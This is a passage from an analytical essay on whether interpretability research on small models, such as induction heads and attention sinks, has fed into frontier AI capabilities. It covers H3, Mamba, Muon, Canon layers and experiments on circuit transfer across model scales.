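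Fu and colleagues wrote that studies of the mechanisms inside transformers had informed both the design of H3 and their choice of tasks. Their paper came out less than ten months after the induction-heads paper.

It is less clear that the H3 team needed the interpretability findings. They took associative recall from a 2016 paper that predates transformers, and multiplying signals together is a standard technique in older recurrent networks. Their results also suggest that the induction-inspired layer mattered less in the hybrid, which was the version they scaled up. Without attention layers, H3 scored three points better than Gated State Spaces, which failed the induction task almost completely. With two attention layers, Gated State Spaces scored 19.8, only 0.2 worse than the H3 hybrid, so the attention layers accounted for most of the hybrid's performance. The team probably saved some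 time by using interpretability to decide which abilities to look for, but the components already existed.

### Hyena and the limits of the tests

In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues generalised H3 and made the tests harder. They described their tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. On associative recall with a vocabulary of 30 tokens and a sequence of 131,000, Hyena scored 97.2% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for H3. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters and no attention layers roughly matched the perplexity of a GPT-style transformer while using about 20% less training compute.

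Designs like H3 and Hyena still trailed attention by up to 2.1 perplexity points in *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which trained 17 models on the same data, with a stronger transformer for comparison. Poorer recall explained 82% of the average gap, although the tokens that needed recall made up only 6.4% of the text. On those tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

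Surprisingly, the weaker designs had passed the recall tests almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues, some of whom had worked on H3 and Hyena, found that the tests were too easy. Each sequence had a small vocabulary and only one question, always in the same place. In real text, a model may have to recall several things at once, at distances that change from sentence to sentence. H3 and Hyena handle changing distances inefficiently because they combine tokens with filters that stay fixed after training.

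Although most of the original gain did not survive, toy recall tasks remained useful for diagnosing designs. The team wrote a harder test with many questions per sequence and used it to work out that the layer lacked a way to change its behaviour according to the input. Hybrids that applied a little attention where the text repeated itself closed 97.4% of the gap.

### Mamba and the later hybrids

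Mamba, a state-space design from December 2023, has a stronger claim to lasting influence. Gu and Dao (2023) wrote in *Mamba* that its main innovation built on intuition from the induction task and from a task of copying selected tokens. Dao had also co-written the H3 paper, and Mamba's basic block was a simplified H3 block. Earlier state-space models applied the same update rule to every token. Mamba computes the parameters B and C and a step size from the current token, so it can store one token and ignore the next. It solved the induction task on sequences of more than a million tokens, and its 3-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice its size.

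The credit is again explicit, though Gu and Dao might have managed without the finding. They called the selection mechanism quite natural and noted that earlier work had tried special cases of it. The obstacle had been speed, because an update rule that changes with each token rules out the fast method used to train earlier state-space models. They solved this with an algorithm designed around the memory of graphics chips. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (H3) also contributed to this solution, through ordinary engineering that had nothing to do with induction heads. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a review of state-space designs, describes H3's fast convolution code as a direct ancestor of the later hardware-aware code.

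By 2026 large developers were using designs much like the H3 hybrid. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes two patterns in recent frontier models that use linear attention. Some developers, including Kimi and NVIDIA, mix linear attention layers with a small number of full attention layers, and others use attention that covers only the most recent tokens. Some of these models are arguably too small to be called frontier models. Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

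The documented influence of induction heads on this pattern is limited to Mamba's selection mechanism and the recall tests, which *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) built into a larger set of toy tasks for choosing architectures. Other parts of the pattern predate H3, including linear attention. Fu and colleagues said that mixing state-space layers with attention wasn't new, and Gated State Spaces had already done it.

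Engineers were still using such tests in November 2026. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) applied a two-layer recall task to a design related to Kimi Linear, with mixed results. With a poorly calibrated learning rate, one version averaged 25.1% but reached 74.4% in a single run, so a developer who relied on one run could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Wache's warning and Chan's reply

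Magdalena Wache's 2023 post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. She didn't expect H3 or Hyena to speed up AI progress much, and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. She was concerned because the papers showed that understanding systems better could advance capabilities as well as safety. She considered this a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but thought keeping it private would also have serious downsides, and she didn't reach a firm conclusion.

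She also pointed out that the Hyena team had thanked several groups for inspiring research on the mechanisms of transformers, including Nanda's for a 2023 study, almost certainly the one on clock arithmetic. Nanda had considered such work the least worrying kind of interpretability. The acknowledgement is weak evidence of influence, since Hyena's design comes mainly from H3, but it shows that people working on capabilities read toy-model research closely.

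Lawrence Chan, who had written the earlier post on publication with Hobbhahn, replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. Researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He thought most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. He did not conclude that researchers should publish everything. So few advances last that each case provides little evidence, and one that did last could have a very large effect. He added that concern about H3 was one reason he and Hobbhahn had written their post.

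Another commenter thought the type of interpretability mattered more. All the capability papers they knew of relied on Anthropic's exploratory work on transformers, which tried to understand the architecture in general. The commenter preferred research aimed at a model's values, because any use for it would probably be a safety use. Chan answered that it was unfair to judge exploratory work by whether it had already solved particular problems. If the commenter was right, the restriction targets the wrong research. The exploratory work on induction heads began with two-layer models that have no practical use, and a toy-models-only rule permits research on such models.

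Chan's statement was reasonable in 2023, when H3 and Hyena were the main examples, but it now needs qualifying. The Mamba paper credits the induction task, and later state-space designs build on Mamba, so the discovery of induction heads has probably contributed something to models that large developers have released. Nobody has shown that the contribution was necessary, or that it made any model the best of its time. Attention sinks challenge his statement in a different way, because OpenAI was one of the companies that responded to them.

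### Attention sinks

The weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens have to add up to one, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Many models therefore put most of the weight on the first few tokens, whatever they are. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found this in the open models Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia, and named it the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

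Xiao and colleagues were trying to make language models handle long conversations with limited memory. One way to save memory is to store information about only the most recent tokens. When the researchers tried this with a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, its predictions failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out, with a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping four initial tokens along with the recent ones lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks still gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. The method allowed existing models to process texts of four million tokens without further training, and it ran up to 22 times as fast as the only workable alternative.

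A more basic remedy is to let a head pay attention to nothing. Normally the weight on token i is

exp(s(i)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(n))]

where s(i) is its score. Evan Miller had already proposed adding 1 to the bottom of this fraction. Suppose that there are three tokens and each has a score of −4, meaning that none is relevant. The usual formula still gives each a third of the weight. With Miller's extra 1, each gets less than 2%, and about 95% of the weight goes nowhere.

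Xiao and colleagues tested Miller's formula on models with 160 million parameters, and it only partly worked. The model that used it still depended on its first tokens. Without them, its perplexity rose to 29,214, far worse than the ordinary model's 27.87. A model trained with a special learned token at the start of every text did better, needing only that token to stay stable.

OpenAI used a similar device in gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has a learned number in the denominator, where Miller had a fixed 1. The card compares this with Miller's proposal and with attention sinks, citing both, but does not say that OpenAI got the idea from either. It also does not compare the models with a version that lacks the extra number, so outsiders can't tell how much it helps.

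The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters, so this kind of design has been used in a large model. Its effect on capability may be modest, however. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that learned biases can absorb the excess attention, but that the altered models perform about as well as ordinary ones. The fix may also be incomplete. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss still relies on unusually large activations at the first token, because its extra number can absorb attention but can't carry information. The main benefits may be cheaper operation and more stable training.

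Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, achieved a similar result with a different method. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added gates to attention. A gate multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1, so it can turn the signal down or off. They compared about 30 variants, using models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The best variant put a separate gate on each head's output. In the 15-billion-parameter model, it reduced perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, while using the same number of extra parameters to add heads only reduced it to 5.953. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

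Qiu and colleagues' gate is a clearer capability gain than anything OpenAI reported for gpt-oss, but it relied less on interpretability research. They cited earlier explanations of attention sinks to interpret their result, but presented the disappearance of the sinks as an incidental observation. They found the best gate by trying the alternatives, so they would probably have found it even if nobody had studied sinks.

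*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, describes a progression from using sinks, to explaining them, to building on those explanations to redesign models so that sinks don't arise. That is plausible as a general description of the field, but the published evidence shows only that gpt-oss's design resembles the earlier research, and that Qwen's gates came from trying different designs.

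Sometimes developers addressed a problem before interpretability research explained it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a particular circuit and found that removing one set of learned biases greatly reduced it. The paper appeared eight months after gpt-oss, so it can't have influenced how that model handles attention sinks, but it could influence later designs. OpenAI's model card describes gpt-oss as building on the architectures of GPT-2 and GPT-3. This is a problem for a rule that treats old models as safe, because developers have replaced GPT-2 but kept much of its design, and a fault in that design may still be present in newer models.

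The original work on sinks could have gone ahead under any of the four restrictions that allowed at least one of the models involved. The 160-million-parameter experiments would have met a size limit, and Pythia and Llama-2 were open-weight. The researchers were trying to make language models more efficient to run and weren't working on safety, so they would have had no reason to adopt a voluntary restriction meant to avoid spillover.

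### Why published cases are an incomplete guide

The most important gap in the evidence is unpublished use inside companies. Outsiders know about the attention design of gpt-oss because OpenAI released the weights and described the architecture, but developers of closed models rarely publish such details. A company could have taken ideas from papers on two-layer models, tested them on its own systems, and adopted some or abandoned them all without telling anyone. Companies may also use interpretability more directly, for example by turning signals from inside a model into training rewards, and outsiders could not detect this from a published architecture.

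Published papers also over-represent successes. A team whose interpretability-inspired layer does no better than the standard one may never publish the result. H3 and Hyena are unusual because later researchers, including some of the same people, tested them again and reported where they fell short. Looking only at capability papers that cite induction heads therefore makes such borrowing seem more productive than it is and leaves out the many interpretability findings from small models that no developer used.

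Authors may credit a fashionable discovery to make a design sound better motivated than it was, or fail to credit one they absorbed from colleagues or a talk, particularly if it only helped them decide what to try. This also makes it hard to judge whether they would have found an idea anyway. All the components of H3 existed before 2022, but, as with most inventions, someone still had to notice that they belonged together. Only a company's own records of what its engineers read, tried and rejected could settle the question, and no major developer has published such records.

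## How well small-scale experiments predict frontier results in capability research

Developers rarely publish the ideas they try and reject, but outsiders know their general method. Training a frontier model costs too much to do twice just for comparison, so researchers try a new idea on several small models, measure how its effect changes with size, and extrapolate to the model they intend to build. This method depends on small-model results being useful at the frontier, at least sometimes, while the argument for restricting interpretability research assumes they are of little use there.

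### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models that researchers have already trained, that relates loss to the compute spent on training. A simple version is

L = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from small runs. The exponent α determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. For language models it may be as low as 0.05, according to Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%.

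Suppose a laboratory's current method has A = 4 and α = 0.05, and its researchers are considering three changes. The first lowers A to 3.92. The second raises A to 4.1 but also raises α to 0.06. The third lowers A to 3.8 but also lowers α to 0.044. All these numbers are invented except the exponent of 0.05.

| Compute | Current method | First change | Second change | Third change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
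| 1 | 4.00 | 3.92 | 4.10 | 3.80 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.49 | 3.57 | 3.43 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 2.78 | 2.71 | 2.80 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.36 | 2.53 |

The first change lowers loss by 2% at every size, a gain the current method would need about 1.5 times the compute to match. The second change looks harmful on the smallest run, but its benefit grows with size. The third change looks best on the smallest run but ends up slightly worse than the current method. A researcher who tested only at the smallest size would therefore rank the three changes in reverse order. With runs at several sizes, the researcher could compare the slopes and rank the changes much more accurately.

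Some real improvements become more valuable with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the LSTM, the design that most language researchers used before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's growing advantage was visible even though none of the models had more than 29 million parameters. The paper's estimate of about 77 times for 2017 compute budgets is an extrapolation.

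Most of the later adjustments to the transformer behaved like the first change in the table. Each improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the gain hardly depended on size. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could reproduce less than a tenfold gain at small scale. They attributed most of the rest to improvements whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute. This offers some support for the restriction, because a researcher who studies only small models could overlook or discard such an improvement.

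### Designing architectures with toy tasks

Some capability researchers choose designs using artificial tasks that have no practical value. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), Michael Poli and his colleagues scored designs on six such tasks. Three tested recall, one of them with irrelevant tokens mixed in, and the others tested selective copying, compression and memorisation. The team then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Designs that did better on the toy tasks tended to have lower perplexity for the same compute. Engineers can use a correlation like this to decide which designs to try first, but not to predict how large the gain will be.

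Canon layers are a more demanding test, because their designer found them with toy tasks and later tried them on much larger models. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu introduced them in *Physics of Language Models* (2025) after training networks with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial problems, each meant to isolate one ability. On these tasks, the layers roughly doubled the number of reasoning steps a model could manage. A Canon layer lets each token take information directly from its neighbours:

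h′(t) = h(t) + w₀ ⊙ h(t) + w₁ ⊙ h(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ h(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ h(t−3)

Here h(t) is the list of numbers representing the token at position t, and the four w's are learned weights. The layers add less than 0.2% to a model's parameters. Mamba and similar designs had already mixed neighbouring tokens at one place in the network, which Allen-Zhu traces to H3.

Canon layers had improved transformers in toy experiments, but in the first trial on real text the gain was generally smaller than the random variation between runs. Those models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size for university experiments. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000. In every setting, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a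 higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best one without them.

The table shows how much less text a model with Canon layers needed to match the final MMLU score of the same model without them. MMLU is a widely used test of knowledge. All the models trained on one trillion tokens. Gated linear attention is one of the alternatives to ordinary attention that use less compute.

| Parameters | Saving for a transformer | Saving for gated linear attention |
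|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 62% |
| 3 billion | 32% | 40% |
| 8 billion | 28% | 24% |

The same change produced a gain that persisted in one design and shrank in another. In a third design, Mamba2, it made little difference overall and lowered the MMLU score at the smallest size.

The failed trial with mid-sized, 1.3-billion-parameter models is the result that most weakens the case for the restriction. Toy networks less than a tenth of that size gave a better forecast, and each run cost 100 to 1,000 times less than a run of the largest models. A rule that allows only toy models would therefore permit the experiment that was more useful to developers.

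These results call for caution because Allen-Zhu was testing his own invention, and 8 billion parameters is still far below the frontier. The toy tasks also showed differences between designs in multi-step retrieval, but the large runs couldn't confirm these because almost every model scored close to chance on even the simplest two-step questions. Two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, have since added similar layers. Allen-Zhu notes the timing but doesn't show that either developer got the idea from Canon layers.

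The same runs also tested recall. In 2023, Arora and colleagues had traced the weakness of lower-compute designs mainly to poor recall, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu put 500 unrelated tokens into the text along with a person's birth year and asked for the year. Transformers answered correctly at least 99.5% of the time, while the lower-compute designs scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 unrelated tokens, none of these designs exceeded 73%, although they matched or beat ordinary transformers on standard benchmarks. The 2023 diagnosis held in models almost six times as large, and it may explain why developers of hybrid models keep some attention layers.

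### From a speed contest to a trillion parameters

Muon is probably the clearest example of a small-scale idea that reached the largest models. It is an optimizer, the procedure that decides how to adjust a model's weights after each batch of training text. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the adjustment to each weight separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. If G is the matrix of proposed adjustments, researchers can write it as

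G = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ gives the strength of the adjustment in each. Muon approximately replaces G with U Vᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. A few dominant directions can then no longer crowd out the rest.

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the Muon optimizer in 2024 through a contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Moonshot then used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how the developers adapted Muon for this purpose by adding weight decay, which stops weights from growing too large, and adjusting the size of the updates. Moonshot later used a variant for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. By mid-2026, DeepSeek had used Muon to train a model with 1.6 trillion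 parameters on 33 trillion tokens, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), credits the optimizer with faster and more stable training. DeepSeek was still refining its use of Muon that September, when its engineers got better results for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) by applying it to each attention head separately.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to the AdamW optimizer and found that the speedup from the best ones, including Muon, fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A careful observer who extended that trend to a frontier model would have predicted no gain from Muon. The paper also showed that many reported speedups of two times came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing just the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, could double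 the speed of a popular recipe for a 100-million-parameter model.

The explanation may be how researchers chose the settings for larger models. Qiu and colleagues at New York University worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model gets wider. With those rules, Muon kept a speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the speedup quickly disappeared with the wrong rules. Their experiments stopped well short of a trillion parameters, but two companies have chosen Muon for very expensive training runs, which suggests it still helps at that size.

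### Ideas that failed on larger models

A scaling law derived from small models can fail on larger ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training text. The rule strongly favoured larger models. In 2022 another team found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small models his team had used. Gundlach and colleagues show that the two rules give similar results within the range Kaplan's team tested but diverge beyond it.

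Hyper-connections failed for a different reason. In an ordinary transformer, a residual connection carries each layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. Hyper-connections widen this path into several parallel streams and mix them at every layer using a learned matrix. They seemed to improve performance, but DeepSeek's engineers found that training often became unstable when they stacked many layers, a problem that might never appear in a shallow test network. If each layer amplified the signal by 10%, for example, four layers would amplify it by 46%, while sixty would multiply it by about 300.

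DeepSeek repaired the idea by requiring every entry in the mixing matrix to be zero or more, and every row and column to add up to one, so that mixing could no longer amplify the signal. It then used the repaired version in the 1.6-trillion-parameter model. An idea that fails at scale may therefore only need more work, which a developer with a strong engineering team may be able to do.

Nobody outside the frontier AI companies knows what share of ideas that work in small experiments still work at frontier scale. Muon and Canon layers are well documented because they worked. They show that some small-scale ideas can be valuable, but Lawrence Chan could still be right that most extra structure stops helping as networks grow.

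### Why this applies only partly to interpretability

In all the successful cases, researchers changed how they built or trained a model and measured its performance directly, so they could plot the results at several sizes and extrapolate to larger ones. Most interpretability findings, such as a map of a circuit in GPT-2 or a probe that detects false statements, don't involve a change to training and have no loss curve to extrapolate.

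Before an interpretability finding can improve a frontier model, a developer has to turn it into a design, as the H3 team partly did with induction heads, and the design has to keep working at larger scale. Suppose one interpretability finding in 20 suggests a testable design, and one design in ten still helps at the frontier. Then one finding in 200 leads to a frontier improvement, compared with one in ten papers that propose a design outright. These fractions are guesses, but the extra step makes interpretability less risky than ordinary capability research on the same small model.

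The extra step is easier for general findings about training or architecture, such as an explanation of how networks retrieve information. For these findings, the share of capability harm that remains when researchers move to a weaker model (b in the value model) could be close to 1, even if they move to a toy model.

### What changed in 2026

Published ideas matter more if progress comes from better methods rather than bigger budgets. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits algorithmic progress with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish said much the same, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that progress could speed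 up as AI does more of the research into algorithms.

Small experiments predict some kinds of algorithmic progress better than others. Kaplan considers pretraining loss a good forecast of a model's strength after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. But it doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. An experiment that measures loss on a small model would have missed most of o1's improvement over GPT-4o.

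Companies may also count some of the effect of extra compute as algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they compare the compute used to train a new model with the compute their old methods would have needed to match it. In his invented example, this gives a gain of about 3 times, while testing the new methods at the previous year's compute gives 2.5 times. The difference is modest here but would be much larger over a decade in which compute grew enormously.

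AI agents now also do part of the research. The evaluation group METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the findings, including METR's judgement that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, as McCandlish noted in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

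Neither METR nor Anthropic has published a figure for the cost of testing other people's small-model ideas, so any estimate is an inference. To test an idea, someone has to find the paper, write the code, choose sensible settings and run the experiment. AI agents can probably do much of the first three steps, but running the experiment still requires chips.

Suppose a company wants to try 100 published ideas. Each idea costs $5,000 in engineering time and $500 for a toy run. The five most promising then go on to runs with 8 billion parameters at $100,000 each, the only cost here based on a real experiment. The total is $1.05 million. If agents reduce the labour cost to $250 per idea, screening becomes about seven times cheaper, but the total only falls to $575,000, which is still more than half the original.

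Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar point about research as a whole, using a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half after counting the extra compute the company would have bought to keep its faster researchers supplied.

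If labour becomes cheap while compute stays scarce, developers have a reason to do even more of their testing on small models. That would probably weaken one limit on capability spillover from small-model research, which is that engineers haven't had time to try most of it. A company could have agents read thousands of interpretability papers and test anything promising on small models. But those agents could also come up with ideas of their own, so the company might soon have made the same discoveries without the papers. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

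Anthropic, at least, acts as though information about how to make progress faster is worth withholding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. McCandlish said the evidence could give others a roadmap, though he also cited commercial sensitivity. It concerned the causes of Anthropic's own acceleration, and is surely more useful to a competitor than a typical paper about GPT-2.

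## Experiments on whether interpretability findings carry over from small to large models

Interpretability researchers have no loss curve to extrapolate, so they test whether a finding transfers by looking for the same thing in a larger model, but "the same thing" can have several meanings. Suppose someone discovers that an attention head in a small model copies people's names. A larger model might contain the same circuit. It might share only a general fact about representation, such as storing politeness as a direction in its activations. Or the two models might have nothing specific in common, but the researcher's method, switching off heads to see what breaks, might work on both. People who disagree about whether findings transfer are often talking about different kinds of transfer.

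### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They used four tasks that even small models can learn. In the best-studied one, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the other three, the model should choose a pronoun that fits a name, a year that comes after the one mentioned, or a verb that agrees with its subject.

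For each task, they estimated how much each connection between components mattered and kept the smallest set, called a circuit, that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. To check the circuit, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from a sentence with the opposite answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still outputs "Mary", the circuit is enough to do the task.

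The circuit for the names task works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass this information on, which stops later heads from attending to "John". The final heads then copy "Mary" to the output or make "John" less likely. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect came from the heads they had found. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final heads, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

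The heads that carried out the task changed during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task because other heads took over. Circuits in larger models also contained more components. A description of the algorithm therefore transferred well, but a list of the heads that carry it out could become inaccurate as a single model trained.

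These tasks were an easy test of transfer, because Tigges and colleagues had to choose ones that small models can do. They thought that harder tasks, which allow more varied solutions, might well show different trends. They also studied only one family of models.

Larger circuits aren't necessarily harder to isolate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a circuit made up about 30% of the connections in the smallest Pythia model and about 3% in the 1.4-billion-parameter version. The circuit could still have grown, since the larger model has far more connections in total. But the larger model's circuit reproduced the full model's output probabilities less exactly.

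Finding the same components in use in two models or tasks can be weak evidence that both work the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and a test of science questions. Some components may be necessary for almost everything a model does, so identifying them explains little about how it does any one thing. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks.

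### Old models may mislead more than small ones

A model's design may matter more than its size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with Alibaba's newer Qwen2.5 family, in which groups of heads share them. Venkatesh switched off heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage to performance on each task.

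| Model | Names task | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Results differed much less between small and large models within a family than between the two families. According to Venkatesh, most deployed frontier models share keys and values in a similar way, so they may be easier to analyse than the Pythia results suggest. This is a problem for a rule that steers researchers towards old models, because a small new model might be a better guide to frontier models than a larger old one.

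The two families also differ in their training data and methods, so Venkatesh couldn't show that shared keys and values caused the difference. Some of the Qwen2.5 results have another possible explanation. In both models in the table, the critical head for names and facts was in the first layer, so switching it off might just garble the input to everything after it. In that case, the experiment wouldn't have located a circuit for facts.

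*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) also found that circuits differed between architectures in models of about a billion parameters. If the same is true above 70 billion parameters, a circuit found in one company's model won't apply to another's, and researchers will have to analyse every frontier model separately. The paper does not rule out broader regularities among models that share a design.

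Researchers might still use a small model's circuit as a hint about where to look in a large one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, scored the importance of each component of a small model and trained a matrix to predict the scores of a larger model's components from these. They kept only the components with the highest predicted scores and measured how much of the larger model's behaviour remained. The table gives their results for multiple-choice questions. The last column shows how far the predictions closed the gap between the baseline and a direct search of the larger model.

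| Small to large model | Baseline | Predicted from small model | Direct search | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 to 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | about 105% |
| Llama 3, 1 to 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3 to 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
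| Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 3 billion | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues reported higher recovery rates, such as 50% for the second row, because they divided the predicted score by the direct one without subtracting the baseline. The first row also makes transfer look more successful than it was, because the direct search did badly on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and so wasn't difficult to match. For Qwen2.5, the small model's circuit hardly helped, even though the larger model was at most six times the size of the small one.

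### Multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla

Some circuits can't transfer from small models because small models don't have them. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one such circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They first tested three sizes of the model on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test. They scored each size once by the letter it chose and once by the answer text to which it assigned the highest probability.

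| Parameters | Correct by letter | Correct by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing on the four-option multiple-choice questions would score 25%. The middle of the three Chinchilla models apparently contained some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't match answers to the right letters. On artificial questions that required no knowledge, only the largest model did better than chance. Researchers restricted to the two smaller models would have had no circuit for this matching to study.

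The researchers used methods that others had developed on much smaller models, including a version of GPT-2 with about 120 million parameters. Chinchilla's output is a sum of contributions from its components, apart from a final rescaling, so they could calculate how strongly each component pushed the output towards the correct letter. Of more than 5,000 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the total effect. They then ran Chinchilla on one question but replaced those 45 components' activations with their activations from a question with a different answer. The model mostly gave the second question's answer, which confirmed that these components largely determine the letter.

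The most interesting attention heads were those that Lieberum and colleagues called "correct letter" heads. Earlier heads bring information about the right answer's text to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads use that information to find the matching letter and copy it to the output. They do this by comparing signals, which the team could compress to three dimensions without losing performance. The team guessed that these signals meant something like "the Nth item in a list".

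That explanation was only partly right. It held when the team changed the punctuation or removed the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads evidently rely on a mixture of position in the list and the familiar letters, but the researchers couldn't say exactly what the mixture was.

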